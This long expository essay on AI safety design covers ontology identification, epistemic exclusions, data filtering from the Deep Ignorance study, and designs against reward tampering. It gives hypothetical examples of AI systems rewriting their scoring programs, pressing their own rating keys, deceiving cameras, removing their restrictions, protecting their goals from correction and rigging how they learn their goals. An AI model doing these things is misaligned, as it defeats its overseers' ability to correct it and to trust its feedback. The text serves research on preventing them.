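Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines the crisis with a machine that has unlimited computing power and a single goal, to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The designer still faces two separate problems:

- *Unknown substrate*: the designer may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is.
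- *Unknown representation*: the designer may know exactly what diamond is, but not how to find it in the machine's model.

AIXI has an extreme form of the second problem. One of the programs it considers might simulate the world atom by atom, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in the simulation.

A designer could solve this by restricting the model class. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine, AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of the indivisible atoms of physics around 1900. All its hypotheses have the same format, so a simple function can count the diamonds in any of them. But real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so every hypothesis in the class is false. The simplest one that fits the experiments describes an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's webcam. AIXI-atomic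 would try to make diamonds in the hypothesized universe outside that computer, and nobody can say what it would do in ours.

Adding quantum hypotheses to the class doesn't help if the goal stays the same. Suppose the machine becomes 99.9999% sure that the world is quantum. Its utility function counts only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, so the count in a quantum world is zero whatever the machine does. A plan that would make a thousand tonnes of real diamond therefore has an expected value of zero. The machine prefers a plan that would make one extra gram in the one-in-a-million classical world, because its expected value is a millionth of a gram. Arbital points out that a machine that is indifferent to what happens in non-classical worlds behaves the same as one that rules them all out.

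A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and states that no candidate formula for it was known. Physics alone can't settle some of the choices involved. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so the agent has to decide whether it counts. Similarly, if people redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will also imply something about how much chimpanzees matter.

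A commenter on the Arbital article objected that the problem is an artefact of the example, since it arises when designers write a goal directly into a hand-made model. A system that learned from its inputs what "diamond" refers to could relearn it by the same process under new physics. This is a good reason to prefer value learners, but relearning works only if the evidence still identifies a single meaning, and the household assistant's old ratings don't.

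### Freezing the class or letting it grow

Freezing the model class at the level where the designer stated the goal therefore preserves the goal's meaning but keeps the system ignorant. An assistant that knows only about dishes, meals and keys can't reconsider what a rating is, but it can't find the fault in the network either. AIXI-atomic shows that freezing the class also doesn't fully protect the goal, because a class rich enough to contain computers can reconstruct the excluded physics inside one of them. If the class is too poor for that, the system has no good explanation for what it observes, with the results described in section 6.

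If the designer enlarges the class later, the crisis comes when the system is more capable. A bad translation in the assistant's first month might spoil a few of the householder's dinners. After ten years, when the assistant also runs her bank account and has become very good at achieving its goals, the same mistake could do her far more harm, and she would be less able to correct it. A designer who expects to enlarge the class eventually therefore has a good reason to do so early.

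One advantage of restriction is control over when the model changes. Arbital suggests that if programmers understood a system's representation and knew it wouldn't change suddenly, they might be able to read each update and repair the goal themselves. But freezing the system's model of physics would not be enough. A learner may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new particles, and that is enough to break a goal written for the old format. The system could also ask its programmers when it is unsure, but this requires a definition of "programmer" that still works after the representation changes.

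### Values that refer to a person's own model

So far the goal has referred to the machine's old model. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values raise a similar difficulty from the start, because they refer to things in people's own models. Most of these things are *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. People want the stranger to actually be happy, not just to believe that the stranger is. They may want this even for strangers they will never meet or think about.

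But a person's model can be wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, since there are no ghosts. A better model contains no ghosts, so an AI that uses one will have nothing to apply the person's wish to. Section 6 dealt with errors in the learner's model of a person, which a designer can at least try to correct. These errors are in the person's own model of the world, which the designer doesn't choose.

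Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but the person notices only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its possible actions instead, but some of them may not fit into the person's model of the world. For example, someone from a premodern society could hardly rank plans that involve genetic engineering.

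Because people also think in coarse terms, a coarse model class could help, but only if its concepts match theirs. If the assistant's model contained the same dishes, guests and moods as the householder's, her wishes would apply to it directly. But suppose she values homemade food, and the assistant's class describes meals by ingredients, calories and cooking time. A homemade stew and a ready meal that heats slowly could have the same entry for all three. No function of those variables could then distinguish the two meals, so no amount of feedback could teach the assistant what she cares about. A detailed physical model would at least contain the difference, though without a label (section 2). A class that matched her concepts perfectly would also include her mistakes, such as any ghosts she believes in.

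### Keeping several levels of description

One proposed solution is to keep the coarse description and add finer ones beneath it. Arbital gives the example of an agent that thinks about wings when it does aerodynamics and about atoms when it does chemistry. A goal could stay defined in terms of the coarse description while the finer ones change. The assistant could learn the chemistry of browning onions without losing the concept of dinner.

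The main objection is that nobody knows how such a system should reason. Arbital reported no known proposal for doing probability theory with a multi-level map, even with unlimited computing power, and said that a working account of just two levels would be major progress. The general question is still open, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) asks how an AI should update its beliefs when the definition of the state of the world may change. Discoveries at a lower level can also split a concept at a higher level, as the network fault did with "rating".

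Arbital also proposes a *transparent prior*, which restricts the form of the learner's hypotheses but not what they can predict. Every hypothesis would have to be written in a language of objects, causes and categories that programmers can read. The designer could then define diamond as "the cause of these pictures of diamonds" and find that cause in whichever model the learner settled on. But the best hypothesis might be a readable description of a computer running an unreadable program. AIXI-atomic got around its restriction in much the same way.

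### Concepts that survive a change of model

Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions, from section 2, would make the crisis milder, because a better model would contain the old concepts too. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's concept is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

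- *Mediation*: once she knows the concept's value, one part gives her no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: she can work out the concept's value from either part alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separate chunks of gas in the same container. Alice can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once she knows it, the molecules in one chunk give her no further information about those in the other.

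Bob's variables must also satisfy mediation but can otherwise be anything. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can then be sure that Bob's variables determine her concept if and only if the concept is a natural latent. If she can recover the concept from either part, it is information the parts share, and Bob's variables must contain all shared information. Conversely, Bob could use the first part as his variable, or the second, so a concept that his variables are certain to determine must be recoverable from each part.

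If Alice is a learner's old model and Bob its new one, the theorem describes goals that survive the change. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. *Natural Latents* claims that the theorem applies widely. This claim relies on a further result, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which covers concepts that the data determine only with some randomness. One step of the original proof was invalid, and a new proof appeared in August 2026.

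The two models have to agree closely about the relevant parts of the world, because small disagreements can produce very different latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^-50. By the usual measure they are only about 50 bits apart, but the first agent's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and the second's contains nothing. A later addition proves that one way of constructing latents is more stable, though the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows. One commenter thought the instability was reasonable, since a single clever experiment can change how scientists divide up a subject, but a designer whose goal depended on the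 old division would still have a problem.

Many things people value may not be natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a critique from June 2026, objects that the standard examples are gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter doubted that even "chair" qualifies, because chairs vary so much physically and are grouped by the fact that one person can sit on them. Another asked whether "honesty" would make sense to a superintelligent system. People don't think of an ant trap as dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard ants as creatures they communicate with, and such a system might see people the same way.

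The theorem also doesn't show where in a network to look for a concept. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth distinguishes the structure of the world from the internal organisation of a system that models it. Natural latents are mainly about the structure of the world. On internal organisation, Ziyin and Chuang explain a 2025 proof about simple linear networks. It shows that two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data by the usual method, learn the same representation up to a rotation, even though most equally good solutions don't share one. This is encouraging, but these networks are far simpler than any chatbot's, and the proof suggests at least six ways the agreement can fail.

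### Learning the translation from easy cases

In *automated ontology identification*, an algorithm would search for the translation, a rule that does the job of the honest reporter in section 4, using only a set of easy cases that people have answered. Correct answers on those cases are weak evidence that it has found the right rule, since the human simulator would give them too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a good score on an exam written for people shows that a language model understands a concept only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do.

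Some researchers argue that no algorithm can do this safely from narrow data. They require the rule never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the easy set. If both guarantees hold, the algorithm can add the new case to the easy set and start again. Suppose the true answer is "yes" in 1,000 cases and people can recognise 100 of them. Each round adds at least one more, so 900 rounds are enough to find them all, provided a suitable predictor is available in every round.

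The resulting rule would be correct even in very strange cases, where the right way to extend a concept depends on what people value. For example, surgery might turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. "The dog is healthy" would no longer be true, whereas "the diamond is in the vault" would stay true if the diamond were mirrored. A rule that treats both cases correctly must reflect what people care about in dogs and diamonds, but the training data contained only plain factual questions. The researchers found it hard to see where the rule could have gotten information about values, and concluded, without a formal proof, that the two guarantees probably can't both hold.

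Critics replied that a rule could label strange cases "ambiguous" instead of settling them, and a planner could choose plans that keep the diamond unambiguously safe. The defenders answered that a rule must contain some information about people's values to identify the strange cases, since moving or rotating the dog is harmless but mirror-imaging it is not. Their argument seems right for a rule that must never be wrong. It is weaker against a rule that is merely reliable, although they suspected that it would still apply. If each round had a 99.9% chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of getting through 900 rounds without one would be about 41%, so repetition would no longer produce a perfect rule, though a designer could still run a few rounds and stop.

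Even with a proof of impossibility, people could still study a predictor piece by piece and decide for themselves how each concept should carry over. They would have to repeat this every time the model class grew.

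## Whether an exclusion lasts in a capable system

A model class can also grow without anyone deciding to enlarge it. Suppose the designer has left the householder's moods out of the assistant's model class. The assistant might rebuild a model of them from parts it is allowed to use, or it might learn about them from its data. If the assistant can change its own program, it might also remove the restriction.

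Such a designer wants what Yudkowsky (2015) called an epistemic exclusion, which stops an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or limits it to models that can't make the best possible predictions. Ideally the exclusion would also be *reflectively stable*, meaning that a system able to rewrite itself would choose to keep it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Epistemic exclusion* that nobody had investigated how to achieve this.

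### Rebuilding a model from allowed parts

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither models what is in your basement nor tries to learn it. Most facts are connected to many others. The heating bill and the damp in the hall floor, for instance, both depend on the basement. An AI that predicts them as accurately as it can will probably end up with something that isn't technically a model of the basement but functions as one. The same problem arises in mathematics, where an AI that must never find out whether 333 is prime can't multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). It also can't add up the digits of 333, because they sum to nine and any number whose digits sum to nine is divisible by nine.

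Suppose the householder is in a bad mood on 30% of evenings. She slams the front door on 90% of those evenings and on 5% of the others. When she slams the door, the probability that she is in a bad mood is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.035), or about 89%. An assistant with no concept of mood can still learn that ratings fall after a slam, and use that in its plans. AIXI-atomic did something similar in section 7 when it rebuilt quantum physics inside a classical computer.

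Yudkowsky added that an exclusion usually has a practical purpose and may only need to be good enough to serve it. The rule about the door is harmless if the purpose is to avoid simulating people who can suffer, but it may already be too much if the purpose is to prevent manipulation, because crude psychology can be enough to manipulate someone (section 4).

### What a competent agent must have learned

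Some rebuilding is unavoidable if a system has to perform well in changing conditions. The *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often cite for this as "every good controller of a system must have a model of it", proves much less. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that it shows only that some best controller is a fixed function of the system's state, and a function that always gives the same output could qualify.

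Their own theorem concerns an agent that keeps making good decisions when somebody changes its environment and tells it about the change. A simple case shows how such decisions reveal what the agent knows. Each afternoon the assistant decides whether to set the table. Setting it is worth 1 unit if the householder comes home for dinner and -1 if she doesn't, and leaving it bare is worth 0, so the assistant should set the table whenever she is more likely than not to come. Suppose it learns that, with probability q, her employer will keep her at work tonight whatever else happens. If she would otherwise come home with probability p, her chance of coming falls to (1 − q)p, and a perfect assistant stops setting the table once q exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). An observer who sees it stop at q = 0.375 can infer that p is 0.8.

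The observer can find causes in the same way. If the council closes the road and the assistant now stops at q = 0.17, the observer can infer from its decisions that closing the road lowers p to 0.6. A correlation between closed roads and missed dinners would not have been enough to establish the effect of closing the road.

Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions, the best decisions under every such change determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, an observer can recover an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret when the regret is small, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, they proved that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

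The assumptions are strong:

- The agent performs well after changes to any variable in its environment, including random mixtures of changes.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision does not influence its utility by changing the environment. Predicting an illness meets this condition, but treating it does not.

The last assumption excludes reward tampering. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

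Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Their *world model* gives the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state. The goals can have up to n steps, and on each goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate every P with an error of at most

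√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses either-or goals. In a kitchen version, the observer asks the assistant to flip 100 pancakes and commit beforehand to one of two goals: at most k land whole, or more than k do. As the observer raises k, a competent assistant eventually switches from the second goal to the first, and the observer can use the switching point to estimate how often pancakes land whole.

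If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.25 for goals of 10 steps, 0.075 for 100 steps and 0.024 for 1,000. An agent that achieves long goals must therefore have learned its environment quite precisely, except about rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit at 100 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

This theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the complete state and can get from any state to any other. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents violated the theorem's performance condition by failing completely at some goals, but Richens and colleagues could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error. They also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about these probabilities.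 That result doesn't apply to BoMAI, which is described as "myopic" but plans over a whole episode.

Both theorems take a list of variables as given, and "she likes onions" can be one variable, so an assistant could satisfy them without any model of neurons or electronics. This helps a designer who wants to exclude only fine detail, but section 1 showed that a coarse causal link between key and log is enough to plan tampering.

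What the assistant must learn also depends on its goal. If its utility is the number in the log, then the panel, the network and the memory cell all influence that utility, and an assistant that performed well no matter how people rewired them would have to know how they work. If its utility is the quality of dinner, the causal theorem doesn't require it to model the wiring, although it would still need to know something about the network to interpret garbled ratings. The householder's tastes matter in either case, so if a designer succeeds in excluding them, the assistant will serve the householder badly when her tastes change.

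This also gives the designer a test. If the assistant keeps serving her well through changes it could handle only with a model of her tastes, the exclusion has failed. If it stops serving her well, that is weaker evidence that the exclusion has held, because an agent may know more than its choices show. Richens and colleagues note that their method can miss what an agent knows if it has a good world model but plans badly. They also don't show that an agent uses the model an observer can extract from its choices.

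### Recognising a forbidden model

To enforce a hard exclusion directly, the designer needs a test that detects a forbidden hypothesis in any form. The best-known proposal is the nonperson predicate from section 4, which clears a program only if it is definitely not a person. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky wanted to use it to prune the hypothesis space of a Bayesian AI. A designer could use several tests and accept a program if any one of them clears it. Quick tests would then approve most hypotheses, and only models of actual people would need closer examination. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no useful test.

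When tests are combined, their errors also add up. If each of ten tests wrongly clears one forbidden program in a million, together they could clear up to ten in a million. An AI that considered a billion forbidden programs might then keep 10,000 of them. It would also tend to favor these programs, because a detailed model of the householder predicts her better than the crude models the designer allows.

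Bogdan Butnaru pointed out in a forum comment that the test must not do the harm it is supposed to prevent. A test that ran each program to see whether it behaved like a person would create the people it was meant to detect. Another commenter suggested that the AI could reason abstractly about a forbidden program without running it, so the ban would cover a method of thinking rather than the hypothesis itself. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction, though such a ban would not prevent manipulation.

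The designer also needs to know when to apply the test. Arbital's requirements include a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human or anything that humans have partly affected. In the kitchen this covers nearly everything, from the price of onions to the wording of a recipe and the height of the shelves. According to Arbital, distant alien civilisations should be easier to exclude, because no aliens are visible and removing them should leave the rest of the AI's model intact. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* accepts that such an exclusion is possible, but argues that it is more practical to make an AI that can think about distant superintelligences without being exploitable by them.

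### Keeping knowledge out of the data

A designer who withholds data doesn't need to inspect hypotheses, but the learner may infer what the designer withheld. Yudkowsky mentions that astronomers deduced Neptune's existence from unexplained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well withholding works for one narrow subject, an area of biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). One model's training data was unfiltered. For the others, they first used a list of key terms to flag documents on the subject. In the stricter version they removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller set for the final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed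 the flagged documents in the final set, which reduced the share removed from that set to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

It was hard to measure whether filtering had kept knowledge out of the models, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice exam for this subject, while guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering reduced scores by less than the best safeguards applied after training did.

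They found no loss of unrelated ability in tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic and professional subjects. But they warned that removing so much text might change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests don't detect.

The ignorance was also fairly durable. The filtered models substantially resisted later attempts to teach them the subject, over 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards applied after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on unrelated text left the ignorance unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps very many in absolute terms, but they think the cost of assembling good material on the subject would be an obstacle.

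However, filtering affected only the knowledge stored in the network. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models used it successfully. A safeguard applied after training reduced this ability, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood all the attacks they tried. Training the filtered models on false information about the subject didn't help and often raised their scores, perhaps because the false documents familiarised them with the vocabulary and helped them guess.

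Filtering also discards the harmless parts of each document it removes. *Knowledge localisation* aims to avoid this by letting the network train on documents about the forbidden subject while confining what it learns from them to a designated group of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Someone must still identify the documents, and the method works only if the knowledge stays in that group. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on what deep ignorance looks like inside a network. They think that methods applied after training usually suppress knowledge without removing the circuitry behind it, which would explain why the knowledge is so easy to restore.

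### From one subject to human psychology

The results of *Deep Ignorance* apply best to knowledge like the kind it studied. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data. They contrast these with *propensities*, such as a tendency to write abusive text, which don't require precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to resist it.

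Filtering out one area of biology meant removing over 8% of the documents, and information about human psychology is spread much more widely. Novels, complaints about late trains and even recipes that apologise for their length all show how people think. A filter strict enough to hide this would leave little human writing to train on. Localisation would run into the same problem, because a network that predicts human writing uses its knowledge of people almost everywhere. Deleting a small group of parameters would probably leave most of that knowledge behind, and deleting all of it would ruin the network.

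A system can also learn about people from its own work. Suppose the householder's ratings average 4.4 after a compliment and 4.0 otherwise, and typically vary by about 1 point from meal to meal. After 50 meals with a compliment and 50 without, the difference is twice its standard error, so an assistant that serves three meals a day could notice it in about a month. Cooking is much less likely to reveal the result of a particular laboratory experiment. Each conversation also supplies facts about the householder directly, and the filtered models could use facts from the prompt.

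The evidence is more encouraging for specific facts about oversight, such as how a company audits its models or where the kitchen log is stored. Like the facts O'Brien and colleagues withheld, these are precise and appear in few documents, so a designer could plausibly keep them out of training. An assistant that can search the house or the network may still find them later.

Scale is another reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues trained small models without preparing them for conversation, and stopped once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the standard exam. They did not test whether a much more capable model could reconstruct the missing subject from neighbouring ones. They proposed studying how the effects of filtering change with scale, which is important here because section 4 was concerned with hiding facts from a system that keeps getting more capable.

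### Restrictions that a system can remove

A system that can rewrite itself may have a reason to drop a restriction even if nobody designed it to resist control. If modeling the householder's moods would slightly improve dinner, removing the exclusion once would slightly improve every future dinner. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues more generally that when strong goal-pursuit acts on everything in a system, a constraint lasts only if something makes it last. A designer who wants an exclusion to last therefore has to know what would make the system keep it.

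A system doesn't have to edit its own code to escape a restriction. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* compares this to people inventing calculators. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, so they built a tool that does it for them. The household assistant might write a separate scheduling program that predicts moods, and then follow its advice. Even a Cartesian agent (section 3), which can't represent changes to its own program, could plan to build such a tool.

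Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, because an AI capable of it would have reason to fear more capable systems, including the one it would become, for much the same reasons that people do. Section 7 partly supports this, since enlarging a model class can leave a goal without a clear meaning, which a system that cares about its goal should be wary of. But this wariness protects an exclusion only if the system sees removing the exclusion as risky. Adding a model of household moods could look like a minor upgrade, and a separate program that predicts them might not look like self-improvement at all.

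People may also remove the restriction themselves. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) call self-improvement a goal that excites the field but is "fraught with danger". They propose that AI systems and human researchers improve AI together. Keeping people involved could help preserve an exclusion if they understand which changes would undo it.

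### Known algorithms and constant supervision

Designers could instead build a system that doesn't improve itself. Arbital describes an AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that gets its power from a very large computing cluster. The programmers watch its processes and the problems it works on, and don't let it modify itself. The exclusion then doesn't have to survive the system rewriting itself, and the programmers know which model class each part uses. If they approve new subjects one at a time, they can never approve manipulating programmers as a subject.

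Maintaining an exclusion in a capable system takes a great deal of supervision. Arbital describes a hypothetical system that tries to open a new area of human modelling once per second, with a person checking each attempt. At five minutes per check, the 86,400 checks each day would take 7,200 hours, or an eight-hour working day for 900 people. Supervisors would also have to catch the system building tools that think in ways the system itself isn't allowed to. Arbital therefore suggests keeping how a system thinks close to how it would choose to think.

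Current language models only partly fit the description. Their developers know the training algorithm, but nobody has listed the internal models of the network it produces. A commenter on Arbital asked how the description would apply to a system that keeps replacing its learned features with better ones. In a related exchange there, a defender of the idea argued that ordinary network training doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. But the defender also wanted the AI's representations to be transparent enough for people to monitor its thoughts, and knowing the training algorithm doesn't provide that transparency.

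Christiano doubted that ruling out self-modification adds much safety. He saw no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and one that helps to design AI, which computer tools already do. In his view, if an AI is building new systems against its owners' wishes, they have already lost control of it. The reply was that AI systems may become very good at designing AI long before they can help control it. Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat, was the example given. It could improve itself to some extent but did not help Lenat with any problem of control. Christiano accepted that keeping the same designs for longer could make control somewhat easier, but he regarded this as another way of trading performance for safety.

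The restriction is a greater disadvantage if the system also can't predict people. In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano compared a system that asks people for every instruction with an otherwise identical one that usually predicts what they would say and only occasionally asks. He thought the first would soon become impractical, because people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. He expected most of the second system's prediction errors to be harmless, since even a weak model of people is enough to predict that they don't want to die. Yudkowsky thought it could be much easier to build a cautious system that makes a burrito without unnecessary side effects than one that correctly predicts what people would think of AI burrito-making in the long run.

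An owner who agrees with Christiano about the exclusion's drawbacks has a strong incentive to lift it, particularly if competitors never adopted it. Christiano thought that developers could stick to known-algorithm systems only if they coordinated to avoid this pressure, and that they would do so only if the world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire.

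## How proposed friendly AI designs choose their model class

If excluding certain hypotheses from the model class is a system's only safeguard, an owner who lifts the exclusion to keep up with competitors leaves the system with none. Many designs for a friendly AI therefore let the system believe the truth about its feedback and change its incentives instead. A household assistant built this way might know exactly how to alter the log but gain nothing from doing so. Most of the designs below take this approach, but BoMAI and the behaviorist genie restrict what the system can believe.

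| Design | Can it model its feedback channel? | Can it model people in detail? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Yes | Yes | It judges the future by the reward program it has now |
| Uninfluenceable learning | Yes, and it needs to | Yes | Its goal depends on facts that its actions can't change |
| Path-specific objectives | Yes, and it needs to | Yes | It gets no credit for gains that pass through protected parts of the world |
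| MONA | Yes | Yes | Training rewards each step for how promising it looks to an overseer |
| Assistance games | Yes | Yes, and it needs to | It is unsure of the shared goal, so it has a reason to consult |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Yes, as part of the physical world | Yes | It has to find itself inside its own picture of the world |
| STEM AI | Only an automatic checker | No | It works on technical problems alone |
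| Scientist AI | Yes | Yes | It estimates probabilities and pursues no goal |

### The rating button as a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows what a decision can affect. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Arrows show causal influence. If the assistant tries to maximise the number in the log, two routes lead from the square to the diamond:

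- action → dinner → key the householder presses → number in the log
- action → number in the log

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses such diagrams to look for an agent's motives. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a directed path from a decision to a diamond. Even then, the motive is not certain, because the effect might be zero.

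The lower route is tampering, and a designer can deal with it in two ways. One is to erase the arrow from the assistant's model, which gives the assistant a false belief about the log, as a ban on stored-reward models would (section 3). The other is to keep the arrow and move the diamond, so that the assistant no longer tries to maximise the number in the log.

### Judging the future by today's standard

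Suppose the assistant contains a small program that scores dinners, and the householder's key presses adjust this program overnight. An ordinary reinforcement learner plans for a high score from tomorrow's program, so it could succeed by rewriting the program. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that goes back to Schmidhuber, the assistant predicts the results of each plan and scores them with the program it has today. If S_t is the state of the kitchen on day t and Θ_t is that day's program, then on day k it maximises

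the sum, over future days t, of R(S_t; Θ_k)

where an ordinary learner would use Θ_t. A program that gives every dinner a 5 doesn't improve any dinner by today's standard, so the assistant has no reason to install it.

If the assistant expects that in the future it will follow whatever program it has then, it has a reason to protect its current program, even from the householder's corrections. If it instead plans as though it will always follow its current program, it has no reason to resist or seek changes.

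*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares three agents on a small simulated board, where an agent should collect diamonds but its program wrongly rewards rocks until a user corrects it. An ordinary learner would change the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect everything. An agent that protects its program would avoid the user and collect rocks. The indifferent agent would accept the correction and collect diamonds, but because it is indifferent, it also wouldn't guard the program against accidents.

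The result assumes that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the householder's guests could read the program, the assistant might rewrite it to look more cooperative.

Wrong assumptions about the feedback channel cause harm during the overnight adjustment. If the network garbles Tuesday's ratings and the adjustment treats them as accurate, the program may start penalising fish. The assistant will then aim to keep fish off the menu until somebody corrects the program.

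The scoring program also needs information about what was for dinner, and an assistant could deceive it by taping a picture of a perfect roast over the camera. In 2012, Hibbard proposed scoring the assistant's beliefs about the dinner instead, since an assistant that taped up the picture would know the roast isn't real. But the program has to read those beliefs correctly. One version of the assistant might record 90% confidence in a good dinner as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might record it as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring program written for the first version would reward the second for bad dinners. This is a small example of the ontological crises described in section 7.

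### Goals that the learner cannot steer

A system that learns its goal while pursuing it may try to learn a goal that is easy to achieve. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined a property that rules this out. Write h for everything the agent has done and observed, μ for a possible environment, and R for a reward function. The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some fixed rule P(R | μ) gives

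P(R | h) = the sum, over all environments μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The right reward function then depends only on which environment the agent is in, so the agent's actions can help it learn that function but can't change it.

In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under either career, because the remaining 9 is still more than the 1 from asking the father.

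Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choices can't change the reward function it expects to end up with on average. The agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap this goal for wanting its own side to lose. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

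In a test of the career example on a small grid, each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the correct career was the one the mother would name. The ordinary learner valued the two careers equally until it received its first answer, which it then adopted. The other learner pursued the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whether or not it went.

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Reward of the other learner |
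|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Goes to the mother for an answer it can already predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second learner uses a construction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to pursue the goal somebody would have written and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it can't learn anything from that note about what the envelope would have contained.

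A household assistant could instead treat ratings directly as evidence of what the householder wants. This learning process is uninfluenceable only if the assistant has a good model of the channel through which ratings arrive. Suppose it gives even odds that she loves onion soup, and expects a 5 with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.4 if she doesn't. It then presses key 5 itself. If it knows that its own press always produces a 5, the entry is equally likely whether or not she loves the soup, so the odds stay even. If it treats every 5 as hers, its confidence that she loves the soup rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20), or 69%, and it could raise its confidence at any time by pressing the key. Excluding the true model of the channel would therefore create the problem this design is meant to prevent.

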